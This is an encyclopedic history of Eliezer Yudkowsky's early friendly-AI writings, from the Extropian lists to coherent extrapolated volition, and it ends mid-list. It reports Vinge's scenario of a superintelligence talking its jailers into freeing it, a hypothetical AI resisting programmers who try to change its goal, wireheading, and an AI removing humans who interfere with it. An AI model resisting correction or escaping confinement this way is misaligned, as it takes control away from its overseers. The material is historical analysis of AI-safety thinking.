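# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work on friendly AI and his claim that AI researchers underrate the risk

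## The setting: transhumanist mailing lists and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and one of the first people to work full time on making advanced AI safe. In web essays, mailing-list posts and book chapters written between 1996 and 2008, he came to argue that an AI able to improve itself would probably destroy humanity unless its designers took great care over its goals, and that the people building AI did not see this. He called an advanced AI that benefits humans and does not harm them a "friendly AI", and used the same name for the study of how to build one. At first he had wanted superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field, to arrive as soon as possible.

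Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college. From 2000 he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he co-founded, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. (A note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) dates the institute to July 2000, while Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, gives 2001.) His first readers were transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Most of them already knew two texts, one by a statistician and one by a science-fiction writer.

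### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the century. He expected it to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. His abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning.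 But he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later retellings omit this condition, including the quotation near the start of Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). One could fairly describe Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI as an attempt to find out what meeting the condition would take.

The idea of machines taking over is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 statement by Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage. Good added a mechanism, which the philosopher David Chalmers later set out as premises. The first is that there will be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is that, if there are, there will be machines at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.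 Good's reasoning supports only the second premise, and Chalmers points out that it assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. It also gives no timetable. Chalmers allowed decades for the last step but thought years a reasonable guess, and noted that some people would say days.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the subject its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain. He called it the Singularity because existing models of the future would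 fail at that point. Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine it, arguing that a person who thought a million times faster than their jailers would surely, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also thought that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour makers who left them out. He considered human extinction one possible result. But he also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen, because engineers might never manage to automate the design of very complex systems.

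### The Extropians and SL4

The best-known early transhumanist group was the Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The group clearly leaned libertarian at first. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Nick Bostrom (2005) writes that its email list was probably more important than its conferences. He counts the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among the list's more thoughtful regulars. Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted there too. Bostrom concedes that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but holds that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He was judging a list he took part in, though the archives give his view some support.

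In September 1998, the Extropians list debated Vinge's concept of the Singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he found talk about the Singularity too wide-ranging to criticise properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks anyone could join in on the list.

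One exchange concerned a calculation that Yudkowsky had published in 1996. It assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that computers as clever as humans take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with the whole infinite series fitting into four years. Hanson asked why the rapid growth in the number of humans had not already shortened the doubling time of computer hardware. Damien Sullivan, another list member, observed that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this had produced steady exponential growth, not an explosion. Within days, Yudkowsky conceded that he did not consider the scenario plausible as it stood, and said he had offered it to illustrate positive feedback. The debate as a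 whole went less well. Vinge used "singularity" so broadly that Hanson gave up trying to pin down what he meant. Yudkowsky then posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each debater sees the Singularity through his own profession and trusts his own field above all the others.

Yudkowsky wanted a narrower forum than the Extropians offered. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) repeated complaints that the Extropians discussed practical matters too little, had nobody with the resources to act, and wrote too many poor posts. His list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and he approved each member. Its charter included a tag for pointing out errors of reasoning in other people's posts. It also ruled out discussion of whether a particular future was desirable in principle, and questions of ethics were to go to the Extropians.

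SL4 was the more important forum. It carried its first email on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. About 200 people read it in 2002, many of them also Extropians. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member remembers a long argument over whether general AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the former member eventually agreed, though others never did.

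Readers on the lists also did some of the reviewing that a journal's referees would do. In April 2001, Yudkowsky circulated the first version of a book-length text on friendly AI in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, inviting open commentary before the official launch. He asked readers to check its index of frequently asked questions before sending objections, because he had already heard so many. The readers were quick and well informed, but most were transhumanists, Yudkowsky ran the most relevant list himself, and no editor could require him to answer objections before publishing.

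The debate stayed mostly out of the journals for several reasons. Chalmers reports that academics largely failed to appreciate Good's article when it appeared, and suggests that the subject's speculative flavour put them off. Academic AI researchers were also busy with other things. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, and could publish on a web page for free. Even so, Bostrom, Hanson and Moravec published on the subject, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

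### AI research around 2000

The founders of AI had aimed to build machines with the full range of human intelligence, and had badly underestimated the difficulty. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) cites the forecasts made for the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as perhaps the most infamous case. Funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. By 2000 most researchers had settled on separate problems with measurable results, such as recognising speech, scheduling deliveries or detecting credit-card fraud. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. A few long-running projects still pursued general intelligence, among them Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements, and Soar, a model of human problem-solving.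 However, a young researcher was unlikely to win a grant by proposing to build a thinking machine.

Few in the field seem to have thought such a machine impossible. Vinge reports that participants at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992 generally agreed that minds could exist on non-biological hardware. Most of them thought computers as powerful as the brain were ten to forty years away. Such a machine would also need the right algorithms, and as late as 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding them. A specialist in speech recognition who never wrote about superintelligence might have considered the danger and dismissed it, or might have had no reason to think about it. The lack of journal articles on superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers believed.

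People who wanted to build general intelligence needed a name for it, since "AI" had come to mean work on narrow problems. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but it did not become widely used. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters for a book on general intelligence, and Goertzel has credited his former employee Shane Legg with suggesting the term. The title page of Yudkowsky's chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. AGI now means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do.

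### Terms and people

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version is better at making further improvements. For example, an AI that writes software could work on the part of its own program that searches for better code. Suppose it needs twelve months to find an improvement that makes it twice as good at the search. If later improvements are just as large and no harder to find, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them fit into two years. But the easy improvements may come first. If each is twice as hard to find as the last, every one takes twelve months and there is no intelligence explosion. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the pace as a contest between growing ability and diminishing returns.

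A seed AI, in Yudkowsky's usage, is an AI built to understand and rewrite itself, starting below the human level. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence too fast for people to respond, and writers often imagine it taking days or weeks. An AI's goal system is the part that determines which outcomes it tries to bring about. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. "Singularity" is the term whose meaning varies most. Kurzweil uses it for accelerating technological change, whereas in the debate over friendly AI it usually means the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear and humans can no longer predict what will happen.

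Six other people recur in the story:

- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, was chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind and supplied a warm endorsement for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.
- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that superintelligent machines would be dangerous and disagreed with Yudkowsky about what goals to give them.
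- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one AI could race ahead of the rest of the world, and his exchanges with Yudkowsky fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, worked for Goertzel at Webmind and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind.
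- Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the Singularity to a wide public in 2005 with the optimistic bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*.

These people and their successors disagree on three questions, and a person can agree with Yudkowsky on one but not another. The first is how fast a self-improving AI would gain ability, and whether anyone would have time to correct a mistake. The second is whether a very capable machine would pursue what its makers meant or something else that satisfied the goals they had actually given it. The third is whether AI researchers underrated the danger or had good reasons for not being alarmed.

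## How Yudkowsky moved from hastening superintelligence to designing friendly AI

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading Vinge's sentence about the world passing beyond human understanding, agreeing with it, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to a transhumanist mailing list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He promised to make clear how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be and offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

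### Why he trusted a superintelligence to be moral

Two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1996) explained the argument behind the word "interim" in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replying to a list member who had questioned his certainty. Most goals serve other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, and he wants the tissue to stop his nose itching. If a tissue is within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so a mind does better if it can question what its goals are for. When people do this, they end at goals that evolution or upbringing gave them, and nothing justifies those goals. Yudkowsky defined the meaning of life as a goal that would justify itself. He argued that such a goal would hold for every mind, much as a first cause of the universe would depend on nothing else.

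Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to routinely question all its goals and so look for a self-justifying one. He expected this search to override whatever its makers had built in, and concluded that the superintelligence would be ethical. He also thought it dangerous to install anything like the Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules against harming people, because they might backfire. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he wrote, he did not, ethically speaking, care if "we get ground up for spare atoms". By the end of the month his advice on AIs was to "give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose", which a critic quoted back at him in *Re: Goal-based AI* (1996).

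He turned this into a design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In September 1998 he announced a draft that was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished (*SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, 1998). It grew out of the debate on Vinge that Hanson organised. Yudkowsky (1998) explains in *Singularity Analysis* that he had tried to answer Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow immediately, and realised that the answer needed its own page.

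The part on goals contained what he took to be a formal result, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, restated it for Bostrom. Start an AI with no goals at all. Let P be the proposition that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and let p be its probability, which the AI does not know. If P is false, every action is worth exactly nothing. The expected value of an action *a* is then

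EV(*a*) = p × V(*a* given P) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(*a* given P).

Because p multiplies the value of every action equally, it does not affect how the actions rank. So the AI can act as if some goal is worth pursuing, and a sensible first step is to think about what that goal might be. Yudkowsky called values that an AI reaches this way "interim" goals, and values that programmers install "arbitrary" ones. He told Bostrom that posthuman minds would find their own goals regardless of the ones they started with.

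The arithmetic is correct, but it only justifies ignoring the case in which nothing matters, without identifying what matters otherwise. For that, Yudkowsky relied on his belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find the answer and feel bound by it. In *Re: AI Prime Directive* (1998), he defended his rule that programmers should never let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. The writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary.

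Dan Fabulich, another list member, objected to the premise in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He argued that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" do not cover every case, since a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. Yudkowsky replied the same morning, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), that the AI need only assume that one option is "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This saves the logic but removes the reassurance, because what is most correct to the AI need not be good for anyone else.

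Bostrom proposed giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If there was an objective morality, they would discover it and revise that value. Yudkowsky said he could accept this as an outcome of the debate, but he feared that the installed goal and the AI's own interim version of it would conflict and drive the AI insane. He explored this worry two days later in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999) by imagining two AIs of the same design, one with a fixed goal of maximising joy and the other with only interim goals.

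Nine years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) located the mistake elsewhere. He explained that he had thought of value as a substance with a natural zero, although the same argument works if every outcome is worth 100. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument that could persuade any mind must be what human beings mean by "right". And because he believed he had shown that the case of a meaningless life could be ignored, he had felt no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously.

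### An institute to save time

If a superintelligence would work out ethics by itself, people still had to build one before something else destroyed the world. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky named nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war. He wanted a seed AI built before that could happen, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core architecture as open-source software. An industry would grow up around it, selling AI as a tool that made programming cheaper, and the profits would attract more developers. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He expected it to start with one or two full-time developers.

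Yudkowsky's plan included almost nothing to keep people safe from the AI itself. He worried instead about politicians and television programmes. He proposed to oppose any regulation of AI and, if it passed, to evade it, moving the open-source work to Australia or China if necessary. By the time the institute existed, he had dropped the open-source development and thought the industry might be unnecessary. He now planned for a private research team to build the seed AI in three stages.

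In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) made a moral case for hastening superintelligence. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and delay would condemn many of the living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He also thought that somebody would eventually make either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He argued that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. Near this passage in the edition he revised in April 2001, he admits that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical" and that friendly AI had since made matters "a bit more complicated".

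The complication had begun as a small worry about fairness. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, recalls believing in 2000 that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody had a good reason to fight over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life had no meaning, and would have a motive to support a rival project that respected their wish. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, whose money had started the institute, and Yudkowsky thought a man who helped him out of altruism should not regret it. So he asked how a programmer would write a fallback morality into an AI, for use if superintelligences did not find a morality through pure logic. He thought this was a minor repair, but it was also the first time he had tried to think about putting morality into a machine as a technical problem.

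An email of 14 September 2000 supports this memory, which Yudkowsky wrote down eight years later. Samantha Atkins, a list member, had criticised his idea of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, began his reply by saying that he would have to drop his other work at some point and write a web page about friendly AI. He now believed that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", which he had not believed two years before. The institute was about two months old, and he already had a different problem to solve from the one he had co-founded it for. His use of default goals was close to what Bostrom had suggested nineteen months earlier, though Yudkowsky does not mention Bostrom in the 2008 post.

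### *Creating Friendly AI* as a design

The web page became *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of about 280 pages officially launched on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would fail as the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could hold the AI by force. He called such assumptions "conservative", in an unusual sense of the word. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction by the institute that appeared on Kurzweil's website in May, explains that a conservative forecaster would expect AI in thirty years, while a conservative person responsible for safety would prepare for it in five.

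Yudkowsky did not want to write a list of approved behaviour, because programmers cannot foresee every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly AI controlling the traffic would find out which side was safer and use that one, so its programmers would not need to settle the question beforehand. In his view, a truly perfect friendly AI would go further and do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Most of the design is therefore about how an AI could recover from its makers' errors.

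In the basic structure, the AI has a single top-level goal, or supergoal, which is friendliness. Everything else it pursues is a subgoal, which has value only because the AI predicts it will lead to the supergoal. For instance, the AI improves its own code because it expects a better program to do more good. If it stops expecting that, the subgoal loses its value. The same holds for its own survival. When the programmers can see that a behaviour is useful but the AI cannot yet see why, they tell it so, and the AI treats their statement as evidence until it can replace it with its own.

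The supergoal itself needs different treatment. The institute's *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory with the absolute supergoal of painting cars green. When the factory decides to produce red cars instead, the AI resists letting the programmers change its goal, because it predicts that it would then paint cars red, which is a failure by its present goal. Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, is for the AI to treat its stated goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself. The words "paint the cars green" are then possibly misleading evidence about what the programmers intend.

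Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that after the first instruction the AI gives a probability of 95 per cent to green being the right colour and 5 per cent to red. The next day the programmer types that the cars should be red and that "green" was a slip. The AI estimates that a programmer would type this with a probability of 90 per cent if red were right, and 1 per cent if green were right. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability of red becomes

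(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

The AI now does better by its own lights if it accepts the correction. With an absolute goal, no evidence could have moved it.

That AI relied on a programmer to notice the mistake. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to find errors that nobody had noticed, by tracing its goals back to their sources. Suppose the programmer misread a customer's order and typed "green". The AI knows that it believes green is the right color only because the programmer typed it, and that the programmer was relying on the order. It checks the order and finds that the customer asked for red. The programmer's instruction was meant to convey the order, so the AI can tell the programmer about the mistake before any painting starts.

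He named two forms of this tracing. In the first, shaper/anchor semantics, "shapers" are the principles behind people's moral judgements, such as the idea that everyone counts equally. An AI that has learned them can predict what its programmers would say about a new case and spot a judgement that contradicts their own principles. "Anchors" let it discover principles that the programmers hold without realising it. The second form, causal validity semantics, extends the idea to the AI's design, including its goal system. The programmers chose that design for reasons, and if the reasons were bad, the AI should regard the design as faulty too and want it repaired.

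All this depends on an AI that can model what its programmers know, what they meant and how they go wrong. The institute conceded that such common sense was hard to build, but argued that someone would necessarily have solved the problem before an AI could do harm or good independently. Nobody had a program on which to test the design in 2001, so it remained theoretical. The design also has a gap. If the stated goal is only an approximation, it has to approximate something in particular, and "what the programmers intend" is a poor candidate for an AI that is supposed to be right even when all its programmers are wrong. Yudkowsky returned to this problem in 2004.

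### Safeguards, and the case against treating the AI as an enemy

He wanted to prevent failures such as wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success and stops pursuing the thing measured. A machine built to maximise a reward signal has a strong incentive to take control of that signal. The 2001 design has no such signal. The AI judges a proposed change to itself by the change's predicted effects on the world, so it would see no benefit in a change that only made it register success.

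Another was the "subgoal stomp", in which a means displaces the end it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky had given an example in his September 2000 email. An AI that tries to be friendly to humans may find them getting in its way. It should remove the interference, for example by making itself independent of human help. If it removed the humans instead, the subgoal of removing interference would have overridden the supergoal of friendliness. In principle a subgoal cannot override the supergoal that gives it its value, but an AI that reasons badly could still make this error, so Yudkowsky added several layers of checks. He also added "injunctions", rules the AI keeps even when its reasoning in a particular case seems to favour breaking them. For the period of fastest improvement he proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would delay a hard takeoff at the programmers' request so that they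 could catch up.

Yudkowsky thought that readers who expected stronger ways to confine an AI were imagining it as a captive human. People retaliate, seek power and resent being used because evolution gave them elaborate machinery for it. The institute wrote in *What is Friendly AI?* that such machinery would no more appear in source code by accident than pepperoni pizzas would grow on palm trees. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers who spend their effort on coercion are guarding against a rebellion that has no cause, and if the AI ever does stop wanting to be friendly, they have "already lost". He wanted a "unity of will", in which the programmers and the AI would work together on the AI's faults. He was equally firm that an AI does not come with human kindness, and that anyone who gives it arbitrary goals and walks away is relying on machinery that nobody has built.

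The argument is persuasive about hatred and resentment, but it is weaker as a reason for doing without restraints, because the green-paint AI also resists its programmers, without any resentment. Yudkowsky answered that the right goal structure removes the motive to resist. The programmers then depend on getting that structure right before the AI is strong enough to resist them. Yudkowsky recognized this. He expected an "infantlike" AI to have little luck in stopping its programmers, and said that certain features had to be in place before it grew beyond that stage.

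### Against regulation

Yudkowsky closed *Creating Friendly AI* with a section on policy, in which he marked each option with a plus or a minus for its effect. Regulation got a minus, as did relinquishment, the proposal that researchers voluntarily give up dangerous technologies. Selective support, or backing AI projects that take friendliness seriously over those that do not, got a plus.

Yudkowsky did not want to wait, because he saw AI as the only dangerous technology then under discussion to which its builders could give a conscience, and he thought a friendly AI would help people cope with the others. He also argued that faster computers would make it easier to produce an AI by brute force, with little understanding of how it worked, but would not make friendly AI easier, so each year of delay would favour careless developers. In May 2001 the institute estimated that making an AI friendly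 would take little effort compared with making an AI in the first place, which it believed possible within ten years.

Yudkowsky argued most fully against suppressing technology in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he discussed nanotechnology, the technology he feared most. He argued that if democracies banned it, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. He also thought that enthusiasts for one technology who tried to ban another would invite retaliation, and that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI. He supported stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, but likened refusing to develop them to leaving the atomic bomb to Hitler or Stalin. The comparison assumes that a technology benefits whoever builds it, but a machine that kills everyone, including its makers, gives a rogue state no advantage. Yudkowsky soon decided that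 he had been proposing to build such a machine.

### The reversal of 2002

Yudkowsky dates the change to late 2002 and connects it with coming to understand, in full generality, what an "optimization process" is: anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) picks this as the moment when his folly ended. He warns that he is unsure of the order of events in those years, and even of the year they happened, and that people who were there have already corrected him once.

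With the new idea, he reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as the proposal was coherent, it would have killed everyone. His careful arguments for speed would not have prevented this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes the goal of a safe AI as a small target in a large space of possibilities, which a builder who does not know the rules has no reason to expect to hit. He had earlier argued that going ahead without full knowledge was an acceptable risk, but he now saw that he had never regarded the risk as real. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but does not wear a seat belt.

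He concluded that he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He found this hard because people who wanted to build general intelligence gave credit for working code, or at least for being ready to write some, but not for saying "I'm not ready". He decided that the only safe rule for someone as ignorant as he had been was to stay put until he positively knew there was no landmine ahead. He later used the episode to explain how other researchers go wrong.

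His account is difficult to verify. A commenter under the post cited a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky still favours AI over enhancing human intelligence, arguing that nobody would pay for enhancement while computers kept getting faster. The commenter could not tell whether he had written it before or after the realisation. Documents from before and after that date are better evidence that his estimate of the difficulty changed between 2001 and 2004. In 2001 the institute described friendliness as a small addition to the work of building an AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) called a goal framework that does not automatically wipe out the human species "the hard part".

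Shane Legg objected to the new policy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that someone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and that the careful group is unlikely to finish first because the solution will take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. A harsher one compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it quietly all his life. Legg's objection is the more serious one, because it means that one group's caution protects nobody unless the others are cautious too, though it does not show that building first is safe.

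### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky kept his aim after stopping, and in 2004 he divided the work into three problems. The first was keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. The second, and the hard part, was finding a framework for the goal that would not end in disaster. The third was choosing "something nice" for the AI to do. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was his answer to the third problem, and he warned readers not to let it distract them from the other two. He wrote that arguing about it was fun and amounted to planning the victory party before the revolution.

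Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Writing an AI's goals is a much harder version of the same problem. Here Fred has no idea what to ask for, though he certainly wouldn't want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

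The AI would therefore start from a detailed model of each person's mind and work out what that person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky calls the procedure the "dynamic" and defines the result by a series of conditions:

- The person knows more, as Fred does once he knows where the diamond is.
- The person thinks faster, or more cleverly, and so finds better ways to get what they want.
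- The person is more the kind of person they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred and would be horrified later, then killing Steve is no part of his volition.
- People have "grown up farther together". The AI models them influencing one another, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
- The AI acts where the results converge and people's wishes agree, and leaves options open where they do not.
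- The same standard applies to the procedure. People's extrapolated wishes decide which of their desires should count, and can rewrite the dynamic or replace it.

Three quantities measure how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable a volition is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, but if it is long, they would find it incomprehensible.

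Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky's example is a distant future humanity that has an 80 per cent chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

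Yudkowsky wanted to avoid putting his own morality, or any programmer's, in charge of the future. He also wanted to leave room for moral growth and to give people no motive to fight over whose values went into the machine. Worry about such a fight had first led him to friendly AI in 2000. CEV also fills the gap in the 2001 design by specifying what the stated goal is supposed to approximate.

The main objection is that human wishes may not converge. People might learn everything there is to know and still disagree about God, punishment or the treatment of animals, because they reasoned well from different values. Yudkowsky allowed for this by having the AI do nothing where there is no agreement. If the whole result is too chaotic, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

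That reply offers protection from a bad CEV but doesn't show that a good one exists. In Yudkowsky's view, a shutdown is safe only for a while, because less careful builders are close behind. Whether wishes cohere also depends partly on settings that the programmers choose, such as how heavily to discount muddle and distance, or how to model people growing up together. Different reasonable settings could give different answers. The extrapolated people may correct the settings, but the procedure that produces the correction has already used the original settings. Yudkowsky called his three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. Goertzel came to doubt the extrapolation itself.

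### Who should build it

The institute intended to build the AI that would carry this out. In 2004, Yudkowsky pictured the institute finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence before anyone else built something that could merely improve itself. He had first set out to beat nanotechnology, but now he was racing other AI projects. His rivals had the advantage because they had more resources and could use any design that worked, while he could use only designs he could show to be friendly.

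Later critics from the same community questioned whether any team could be confident enough to go ahead with building a friendly AI. Doing so requires correct answers to many philosophical problems at once, including those about value, decision and personal identity. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) argues from the record of past attempts at philosophical problems that a team that believed it had solved all of these completely and correctly would very probably be mistaken. Yudkowsky's answer in CEV had been to leave as many of the questions as possible to the AI, but the programmers would still have to give it a correct procedure for answering them.

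The aim could also be criticised as illegitimate, since a handful of people would have decided everyone else's future without asking them. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant accepted most of this criticism but said it was not specific to the institute. Any project that builds a superintelligence, the participant argued, will rely on its own theory of ethics, put a few people in a position to seize enormous power, and endanger a world where most people do not want it to proceed. If it waits for global consent, someone else will build the machine first. This is a fair defence of the institute against its rivals, but not against the view that nobody should build such a machine yet.

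Other critics argued that Yudkowsky had helped start the race he feared by announcing this aim. They pointed to Legg's company, DeepMind. Legg reportedly came across the idea of general AI through a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Another participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* replied that Yudkowsky's decision to give the talks and make the introductions was separate from the institute's plan to build an AI, and that either could have happened without the other. The participant also doubted that DeepMind's founders were motivated by an expectation that the institute would succeed.

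## Why Yudkowsky held that self-improving AI is dangerous by default

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for the danger in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. He had a draft by August 2006. Announcing it on a mailing list, he called it the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which was mostly a design. The chapter explains why he thought such a design was needed.

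Yudkowsky (2008) begins by observing that very few people would knowingly press a button that would cause a global catastrophe. He worries more about people who would press it because they were confident that it did something else. His argument therefore does not depend on malicious people or on an AI that comes to hate its makers.

He does not number his premises. In its strongest form the argument runs:

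1. Possible minds differ from one another far more than human minds do, so an AI will not have human motives merely because it is intelligent.
2. Intelligence gave humans their power over other animals, and an AI could come to exceed humans by a comparable margin.
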